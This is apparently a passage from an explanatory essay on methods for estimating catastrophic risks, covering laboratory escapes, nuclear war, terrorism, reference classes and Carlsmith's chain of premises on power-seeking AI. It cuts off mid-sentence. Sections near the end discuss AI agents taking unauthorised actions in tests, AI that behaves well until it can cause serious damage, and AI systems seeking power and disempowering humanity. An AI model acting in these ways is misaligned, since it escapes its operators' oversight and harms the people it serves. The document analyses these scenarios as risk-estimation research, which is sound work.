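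A benchmark can also understate danger. An employer wants work that is right nearly every time, while someone attempting a cyberattack may be able to fail with little consequence and try again. With a 5% chance of success on each attempt, 100 independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. Retrying helps less than this because attempts at the same task are not independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so more attempts would not have helped much with those.

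The larger gap is between what an AI system can do and whether it causes a catastrophe. Even if a measured horizon showed that a system could carry out a five-week programming project, we still wouldn't know whether it would act against the people in charge of it, whether they would notice, or whether the damage could spread far enough to end civilisation. The concerned and sceptical forecasters already expected similar things before 2030, so another year of rapid growth on benchmarks may not change either group's estimate for 2100 much.

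Trends are more useful for checking people's assumptions about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends agreeing in advance on observable events that would make planners reconsider. One example is an AI system completing software projects of several weeks without help. If we take two working weeks, or 80 hours, as the minimum, AI systems would get there from a 12-hour horizon in about eight months at the fastest rate in the table and about 18 months at the slowest. The report also notes that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years of release because the best systems get nearly everything right. Someone therefore has to build longer tasks in time to find out which rate was closer.

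## What can patterns in human behaviour tell us?

A trend may show when a dangerous technology will become cheap, but the technology will usually cause a catastrophe only if people misuse it, mishandle it or fail to restrain it. People have done all these things with earlier technologies, and some cases are on record. Laboratories report infections among their staff, historians have documented nuclear false alarms, and researchers keep databases of terrorist attacks.

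None of these records contains an extinction. They are most useful for estimating the early steps towards a disaster, such as how often laboratory workers catch a virus, and much less useful for the later ones, such as whether the virus could kill everybody.

### Accidents in laboratories

In 2012 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, though mild cases may have gone uncounted. Critics worried that a lab worker would catch an altered virus and start a pandemic.

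*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the chance that a laboratory doing such research would cause a pandemic. American laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models of influenza, an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

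In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier applied the same two steps to his own laboratory and concluded that an infection would occur and spread less than once in 33 billion years. The estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million at matching ends of their ranges. The table breaks that factor down by the changes Fouchier made.

| Fouchier's change | Divides the risk by |
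|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses (fewer than one, instead of four) | 4 |
| Counts 10 workers, instead of the average of 34 per laboratory | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less easily between people | 2 |

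Most of the gap comes from assumptions about the virus and the safeguards, which make up the last six rows and account for a factor of nearly three million. The two factors of 100 alone make up more than half the gap in orders of magnitude. Beard and colleagues attribute the gap to different readings of the historical data, but only the first two rows concern that data, and together they account for a factor of 14.

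Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, call both the factor of 10 and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They think vaccination and treatment would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also argue that Fouchier counted some protection twice, since many workers in the American record already had vaccines and prompt treatment. Finding no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with any rate up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to the rate they started from.

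Correcting individual factors doesn't close the gap. If we replace the factor of 100 for reduced shedding with 8 and drop the quarantine factor, Fouchier's estimate falls from 33 billion years but is still about 27 million.

A more damaging objection is that one mistake can bypass most of the safeguards at once. In three accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, infectious material left high-containment laboratories because staff wrongly believed it was safe to move. Sealed cabinets in the first laboratory don't protect the people who receive such a sample. If 1% of infections happened this way, the safeguards could lower the risk by a factor of at most 100. With that change, Fouchier's figures would give an escape every 2.3 million years, about 14,000 times as often as he calculated.

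The rate of 0.2% therefore seems a better starting point for an ordinary laboratory. Fouchier is right that strict precautions should lower it, but a reduction of more than perhaps a thousandfold is hard to justify because accidents so often happen in ways nobody planned for.

There is less evidence on whether an infected worker would infect others. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that American laboratories filed 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved infections, and none of those workers infected anyone else. But none of the 11 infections was viral, so these cases are a poor guide to influenza. Viruses have spread from laboratories elsewhere. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in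 2003 and 2004.

The same paper reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu altered to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 0.14% to 1.4% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Natural influenza pandemics have occurred about once every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3% a year, so laboratories would be the smaller source even at the higher estimate. The worst pandemic that Lipsitch and Inglesby consider would kill 1.4 billion people, a fifth of the world's population at the time. That would be a global catastrophe, but more than five billion people would survive.

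### A chain of events leading to nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, searched the literature in 2008 for estimates of how often nuclear deterrence should fail, and Hellman reports that he found none. He then made his own estimate for one route to war, a new crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, divides this route into four steps:

1. Something happens that could set off a major crisis involving Cuba.
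2. A crisis follows.
3. Someone uses a nuclear weapon.
4. Full-scale war follows.

According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), he based his estimate for the first step on three events. The United States began deploying missiles in Turkey in 1961, threatened in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and later planned a missile defence system in eastern Europe. Three events in about 50 years give a probability of 6% a year. He estimated the probability of the second step at 33% and the third at 10% to 50%. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.2% to 1% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon by this route.

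Three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If such events arise at random, finding three in 50 years is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 18% a year. One crisis from three events gives a figure of 33%, but is compatible with a true chance of anywhere from 1% to 91%. Hellman calls his result a lower bound because it leaves out every cause of war except Cuba, but it is a lower bound only if his estimate for Cuba isn't too high.

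A post for the Federation of American Scientists covers all four steps or their equivalent. It describes a preliminary analysis that put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at at least 0.05% a year, and possibly 0.5%. Over a century, these rates come to 5% and 39%. If one such war in a thousand would cause extinction, the fraction that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used for the Cuban crisis, the risk of extinction would be between 0.005% and 0.04% a century. The XPT superforecasters' median of 0.074% by 2100 is somewhat higher but still low, so a high estimate for nuclear war is compatible with a low estimate for extinction.

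Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, model a different route, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and fire back. They treat false alarms as arriving at random at a steady average rate, and use a fault tree to work out which alarms could lead to a launch. The model's inputs include the chance of a crisis between the two countries and the rate of false alarms, which Barrett and colleagues estimate partly from published near misses.

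The chance of a crisis matters a great deal, because leaders are more likely to believe a false alarm if they already expect an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one serious false alarm happens each year, that crises take up 1% of the time, and that leaders would launch after one alarm in 100 during a crisis but only one in 100,000 otherwise. The annual risk is then about 1 in 9,000, and nine tenths of it comes from crises. Yet there are hardly any crises to study. In the paper's *Appendix and Supplement*, the main case of American strategic forces going on significantly heightened alert is the Cuban crisis of 1962.

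Governments may not have better figures. A later paper for RAND found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Does a near miss show danger or working safeguards?

Gordon Woo argues for counting near misses because short records are weak evidence. Beard and colleagues give the example of a 0.4% chance each year that an asteroid of a certain size hits the Earth. At that rate, a century would most likely pass without a hit.

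Counting near misses solves this problem for asteroids. A circle with ten times the Earth's radius has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids should pass through it for each one that hits. Astronomers would see about 40 in a century and could estimate from this, with reasonable confidence, that the Earth is hit at a rate of 0.4% a year. The method requires knowing the ratio of near misses to hits, which geometry gives for asteroids but nobody knows for nuclear crises.

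Without that ratio, a count of near misses adds little to an estimate of the risk of war. Suppose there have been 20 near misses in the 81 years since 1945, and none led to war. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratories, the chance that a near miss leads to war is probably below 3 in 20, or 15%. At about 0.25 near misses a year, the risk of war is probably below 3.7% a year. If historians found another 40, the limit on the chance per near miss would fall to 5%, the rate would rise to 0.74 a year, and the limit on the risk of war would still be 3.7% a year. The number of near misses cancels out, leaving 3 divided by 81, which we could have calculated without knowing about any of them.

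So both interpretations of a near miss are partly right. A longer list means that people get into danger more often and that they get out of it more reliably. To learn more, we have to look at how each near miss ended. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The incident shows a safeguard working if the procedures would have led any officer to the same conclusion, but it shows that the Soviet Union was relying on luck if another officer in his place might well have reported an attack.

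The evidence from the Cuban missile crisis can also be interpreted either way. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes several points at which the crisis could have escalated because of incomplete information, mistakes, or subordinates who acted inappropriately. This is good evidence that leaders did not fully control events. But none of these failures led to war, and estimating how many more would have caused one requires judgement.

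In a chapter on case studies of nuclear risk, Andrew Bennett notes that the public list of close calls is biased and incomplete because governments keep some secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk, though he accepts that case studies can't yield precise estimates. A fuller list would set a lower bound on how often close calls happen, but to set one on the chance of war, someone must also judge the smallest plausible chance that a close call leads to war.

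Such judgements can change quickly. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the danger before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the danger during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber gun, the annual risk rose from about 1.1% to 17%. The chance of four years without a disaster would be 96% at the lower rate and 48% at the higher one, so four such years would favour the lower rate by a factor of only two.

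### How deadly can an attack be?

Terrorist attacks are common enough to provide much more data. Clauset and Young, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, analysed more than 19,900 terrorist events in 187 countries between 1968 and 2004. They found that the frequency of attacks falls with severity according to a power law, in which the probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α). The pattern also held within single weapon types and among major industrialised countries alone.

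The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−(α−1)), so each tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance by 10^(α−1).

If attacks of every size followed the same law, the frequency of small ones would show how likely an enormous one is. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this with the study of earthquakes, where small and large events follow a single power law because the same physical process produces both.

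titotal tried the extrapolation. The data, from more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, established the pattern across about three orders of magnitude. Extending the line another seven, to the whole human population, gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack would cause extinction in the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take this seriously, partly because the exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. The table shows how much that matters over seven further orders of magnitude.

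| Exponent α | Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the chance by | Seven such increases divide it by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 million |
| 2.5 | 32 | 32 billion |
| 3 | 100 | 100 trillion |

The highest and lowest exponents give results that differ by a factor of about 30 billion. The line may also bend, and titotal points out that even a slight downward curve could make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller.

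There is also reason to doubt that one law covers the whole range. A large earthquake is the same kind of event as a small one, but an attack that killed eight billion people would be a different kind of event from a bombing. A bomb kills the people near it, while a weapon that could kill everyone would have to spread by itself and reach people on remote islands. The bombings in the database provide no evidence about whether anyone can make such a weapon.

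### Who would want to kill everyone?

Most terrorists want something from the survivors, such as territory, a change of policy or a new government. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists a few exceptions. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front argued for using engineered viruses to remove humans from the Earth, and a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to kill most of humanity to protect nature.

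These cases show that the wish exists, but nobody has counted how many people have it. titotal guesses that fewer than one person in 10,000 would press a button that sent an asteroid into the Earth and killed billions. Even one in 10,000 would be 800,000 people worldwide. If one person in 10,000 had the skill to make a dangerous pathogen, and skill were unrelated to the wish, about 80 people would have both. The two are probably related, but we can't be sure whether skilled people are more or less likely to have the wish.

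Working in a group makes an attack harder in some ways and easier in others. titotal argues that diverting an asteroid would take dozens or hundreds of people, and that it is astronomically unlikely they would all want the same massacre. This is persuasive if an employer picks the team at random, but a cult recruits people who already share its aims or can be taught to share them. An attacker using a new pathogen would also have to test it on people in different places without attracting attention. As technology lowers the number of people an attack requires, the fact that few people want a massacre offers less protection.

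So far very few bioterrorists have succeeded on any scale. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a report that found 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed anyone. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019. States have done more harm. Historical reviews list 18 uses or possible uses of biological weapons by states from 1915 to 2000, and one Japanese attack in China caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

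### Estimates for biological attack

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways. The first uses the 2008 Oxford survey, whose respondents gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.

The second approach starts from an official American risk assessment, which estimated that accidents in experiments on dangerous pathogens in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse and multiply it by four to cover other countries. They then assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".

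The third approach extends power laws for terrorism and war to events with more than five billion deaths, and assumes that one in ten such events would end in extinction. For terrorism, it assumes one biological attack a year. For war, it assumes that a new war starts every two years and that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the very largest wars.

| Approach | Annual risk of extinction | Over a century |
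|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey | About 1 in 4,600 | About 2% |
| Pathogen research | 1 in 63 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 1 in 2 million | 0.005% |

The highest estimate is more than 10,000 times the lowest. It comes from the survey, and nobody knows what the respondents based their answers on.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate relies on some pessimistic choices, although they describe their models as conservative. It uses an exponent of 1.5, the lowest in titotal's range. An exponent of 2 would make the estimate about 70,000 times smaller. They also assume that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 recorded incidents killed anyone. Correcting that would lower the estimate by another factor of about 40.

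They call the models conservative because history doesn't include the technology that worries them most. If advanced biological weapons become cheap and easy to make, we will learn little about future attacks from past ones. This seems right, so even a very reassuring record could leave the future risk uncertain.

They also argue that accounting for uncertainty usually raises a tiny estimate. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the annual risk is one in a billion, but sees a 1% chance that her model is wrong and the risk is one in 10,000. Her overall estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the figure she thinks most likely. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the possibility that her model is wrong, so the record of past attacks has little influence on it.

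### What should we compare advanced AI with?

AI more capable than people has no track record, because nobody has built it. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a rough analysis from 2023, Freitas-Groff looks for reference classes that such AI might belong to. The table gives his results for the 50 years after such AI arrives. His averages weight some cases more than others.

| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Weighted average |
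|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged threats to humanity | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |

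Depending on how the classes are weighted, the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff also estimates that between 5% and 60% of the resources people now control would pass to AI. This range mostly describes shares of resources, so 60% doesn't mean a 60% chance that AI takes over everything. The estimate is based partly on how much of the world's resources humans have taken from other animals, and how much governments and companies control compared with individuals.

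The estimate from the class of more capable species depends heavily on which species are included. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and the other seven have not caused any known extinctions, so the average across great apes is about 6%. If all 450 primate species count, the average is 0.1%. The estimate changes by a factor of 450 even though the extinction data stay the same.

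Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions depends more on arithmetic than on history. No invention has caused human extinction, so he uses a formula similar to Laplace's. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the formula gives the next one a 0.5/(n+1) chance of causing extinction. That is 6.25% after seven inventions and 0.6% after 81, close to the two ends of his range. The analyst sets n by deciding which inventions would have seemed threatening, and whether nuclear and hydrogen bombs count as one invention or two.

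One objection is that people on each side will pick the class that suits them, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to get a high or low number. The second reply is better, because someone who puts the risk at 10% has to give considerable weight to what humans did to other animals, and a critic can then ask whether the comparison holds. Humans drove many species to extinction by hunting them or introducing diseases and predators, but those species had no part in designing humans, whereas people do design AI. On the other hand, AI might gain power far faster than early humans did. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking that this class gives estimates that are too low.

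He gives the most weight to the class of more capable species because he finds it the most informative. Someone who gave the most weight to other alleged threats would get a much lower figure from the same table. The exercise is therefore a good way to find out where people disagree, but it can't show who is right.

### What can incidents with present AI systems show?

Testers can count how often an AI agent does something its operators did not authorise, such as connecting to a computer outside the test. If an agent does this in 5 of 100 runs, the result disproves any claim that such systems always stay within their instructions, and it gives engineers a rate to reduce. To get from that rate to the chance that AI will cause a disaster, let alone extinction, we would also need to know how harmful the actions were, whether the agent could have done the same outside the test, and whether anyone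 would have stopped it.

A count of zero is not very reassuring either. If an agent stays within its instructions in all of 1,000 runs, the true rate of unauthorised actions could still be as high as 0.3%. At a million uses a day, that would mean up to 3,000 unauthorised actions. These might also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a situation that leads one copy to misbehave could affect thousands at once.

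We could try to extrapolate from small incidents to huge ones, as with terrorism. Freitas-Groff did this for his class of AI systems to date, and calls the fit poor. titotal expects an analysis of deaths from AI would give a very low chance of extinction, but says it would apply only to current technology. We can learn little about an agent that can break out of a well-secured computer by studying one that can't.

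How developers respond to incidents is also evidence. If a company stops training a model after a minor incident, that shows it can notice a problem and is willing to accept a setback to fix it. We should then lower our estimate of the risk from disasters that give clear warnings, but lower it much less for an AI system that behaves well until it can do serious damage, because there may be no minor incident to respond to.

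### When a forecast changes the response

In 2014 the American government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby used their higher estimate to argue for the pause. Fouchier used his lower one to argue for restarting the work, provided other laboratories adopted precautions comparable to his. The higher estimate would no longer apply to laboratories that adopted those precautions because it had alarmed them, and the lower one would no longer apply if a funder relaxed the rules because of it.

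Near misses can have the same effect. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Hellman drew on that crisis to estimate how likely a crisis is to turn nuclear, but leaders in a later one could reach each other much more quickly.

In principle, a forecaster can allow for people's response to her forecast. Suppose an analyst knows that a risk is 10% if nobody responds, and that governments will cut it by 5% of its original size for every percentage point in her published estimate. If she publishes 10%, they halve the risk to 5%. If she publishes 5%, they cut it by a quarter, to 7.5%. The only estimate that matches the resulting risk is about 6.7%, which leads governments to cut the risk by a third, but people are safer if she publishes 10%.

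An analyst may therefore have to choose between being accurate and being useful, and readers can't always tell which she chose. The pressure can also lead analysts to understate a risk. Beard and colleagues say that Hellman openly selected evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by publishing two estimates, one assuming that nobody responds and one assuming that governments take stated precautions, as in the Delphi study of AI risks. If governments then do so, we should judge the study's participants by the estimates that assumed those precautions.

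## Does splitting a risk into steps help?

Decomposition means splitting a risk into steps, estimating each one and combining the results. An analyst can then use records of past events where they exist and judgement for the rest, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did for laboratory escapes and Hellman for a new crisis over Cuba.

Splitting a risk into steps also lets critics say which step they think is wrong. It's less clear that splitting makes the final estimate more accurate, because it can push the estimate too low or too high.

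### Chains, trees and networks

If a disaster requires A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The last two terms are conditional probabilities. Each is the chance of a step if all the earlier steps have happened, which can be very different from its chance as things stand. A hospital manager might put the chance of running out of beds next winter at 2%, but at 90% if there is a severe pandemic. An analyst who multiplies the chance of a pandemic by 2% instead of 90% gets an answer 45 times too low.

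Engineers often use a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. An "and" gate means that every cause below it must occur, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An "or" gate means that any one cause is enough. If two independent causes have probabilities p and q, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). An event tree works forwards from an initial fault through the safeguards that might stop it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety.

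Suppose a reactor overheats if the electricity grid and both backup generators fail. The grid fails one year in ten, and each generator fails to start one time in 100. An "and" gate multiplies these chances, giving 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If a burst pipe could also cause overheating, at 2 in 100,000 a year, an "or" gate adds the two chances, for a total of about 3 in 100,000 a year.

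These calculations assume that the failures are independent. If a flood reaches the site once in 1,000 years on average, and gives the grid and each generator a 50% chance of failing, the risk from floods alone is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 8,000 a year. That is more than twelve times the figure from the "and" gate.

An engineer could add the flood to the fault tree by hand, but a Bayesian network is better suited to shared causes. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to whatever it affects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. It can also update the probability of a cause when one of its effects is observed. If the grid fails, the chance of a flood rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the generators are more likely to fail as well. The drawback is the number of estimates required. An event with ten possible causes, each present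 or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) uses a chain of steps to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the paper, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that also make plans and understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

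| Premise | Probability if the premises above are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
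| Major damage: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for similar disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

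The 65% for feasibility comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't argue for in the report. He gives a 35% chance that major damage doesn't follow, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and give people time to respond. Even after $1 trillion of damage, he thinks permanent disempowerment is less likely than not. Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so six such hurricanes would do about that much damage without threatening human control of the world.

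AI has advanced a great deal since he wrote, but even if we were now certain of both feasibility and incentives, his other four figures would give a risk of 9.9%, not quite double his estimate. Faster progress would raise it further only by changing the later steps, for example by leaving less time to make the systems safe.

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. His central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and whichever considerations are on his mind. When he puts low and high figures into every step, the result ranges from about 1% to 40%. He also doubts the picture as a whole, because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go" and because the people he talks to most about it are already worried.

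### The same steps in other hands

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters for probabilities on the same premises. The table compares some of the reviewers' probabilities with the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

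| Who | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
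| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Using the same steps didn't make people agree. Estimates from the 12 reviewers whose comments are public ranged from one in five million (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). But the steps let us see where they differ. Carlsmith's estimate is about 230,000 times Thorstad's, and their differences on two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment, account for a factor of 32,000. Thorstad thinks it more likely than Carlsmith does that such systems will be feasible by 2070, so news of rapid AI progress should do little to change his mind.

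The superforecasters also expect powerful AI, but they mostly expect people to limit the damage. Multiplied together, their probabilities for feasibility, incentives and alignment difficulty come to twice Carlsmith's figure, while those for major damage, disempowerment and catastrophe come to about a fiftieth of his.

Some of the gap comes from disagreement about values. The catastrophe premise concerns how bad it would be for humans to lose power permanently, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it 50%, because he thought the values of AI systems that escaped correction would probably differ only subtly from ours, and might be better. If the superforecasters had used Carlsmith's 95% instead of 40%, the product of their medians would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

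The estimate also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if people build artificial general intelligence by 2070. They gave that condition a 40% chance, which implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, more than double their figure for 2070.

### Do long chains make the answer too low?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his reasoning about a late stage, where he expected the party to go to great lengths to stop a candidate it considered neither reliable nor electable.

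Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, he points out that once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%. Yudkowsky's explanation, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that Silver probably imagined the later stages without updating his original view of Trump for the earlier successes.

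A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is a strong candidate who passes each stage 90% of the time, and a 90% chance that he is a weak candidate who passes each stage 45% of the time. His chance at the opening stage is then about 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 6%, because a candidate who keeps winning is probably strong. After four wins, the chance that he is strong rises to 64%, and his chance of passing the last two stages is 59%.

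The correction nearly quadruples the estimate but still leaves it low. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, also criticizes the 50% given to each remaining stage, and says a low advance estimate might have been reasonable. One surprising nomination can't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in 50. But Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

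Carlsmith accepts that his own method is open to this objection, and adds two others. One is that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the result. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get a final estimate above about 26% with six premises, or 7% with twelve, however strong the evidence.

The other problem is that a catastrophe can happen even if some of the premises are false. People might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive, or build one out of scientific curiosity. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall. The superforecasters' gap isn't proof of bias, because the product of several medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products.

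Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is much too low. He would rather list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. Suppose there are six, and a cautious forecaster gives each an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 26%, and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. The same reluctance to go above 80% now makes the risk look large. Listing separate routes to disaster can also make the risk look large. Ten independent routes, each given a token 2%, produce a combined risk of 18%, even if nobody has a good reason to take any of them seriously.

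Multiplying the steps of a chain is always valid, so if the answer is wrong, either a number is wrong or the chain leaves out a route. Carlsmith replies that a short chain can hide several things that must all happen. The single step "A terrorist releases a virus that kills everyone" requires somebody to want this, make the virus, and release it without being caught. The virus must then reach isolated communities before anyone can protect them. A forecaster who gives the whole step 1% may not have thought about those communities.

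As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He doesn't put much weight on this, because by then he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would be to randomly assign forecasters to the long or short version. If the long version produced much lower answers, we would know that the extra steps had helped lower them, but not which version was closer to the truth.

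### How errors combine

Suppose each of six steps is uncertain by a factor of 3, so the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower than the estimate. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁶, or 729. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of 3 raised to the square root of 6, or about 15.

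Real errors will usually fall somewhere between these extremes:

| Correlation between the errors in any two steps | Typical error in the product of six steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 15 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 45 |
| 0.5 | Factor of about 150 |
| 1 | Factor of 729 |

Whether splitting improves an estimate therefore depends on how well someone could estimate the whole risk directly. If a direct estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 30, the six-step estimate does better only when the correlation between errors in the steps is below about 0.12. This is hard to achieve when one person makes all six estimates, because someone who underestimates how capable AI will be is likely to put several steps too low.

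The factors in the table can't apply fully to likely steps, because no probability can exceed 100%. Carlsmith's 65%, for example, can't be tripled. We can instead multiply or divide the odds of each step by 3, which moves 65% to 85% or 38%. Doing this to all six of his steps at once gives a range of 0.24% to 29%. The top of that range is still about 120 times the bottom, even though the change to each step looks fairly modest.

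### The chance that the calculation is wrong

So far the errors have been in the numbers. The reasoning that connects them can also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an expert calculates a very small risk, the result is really the risk if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

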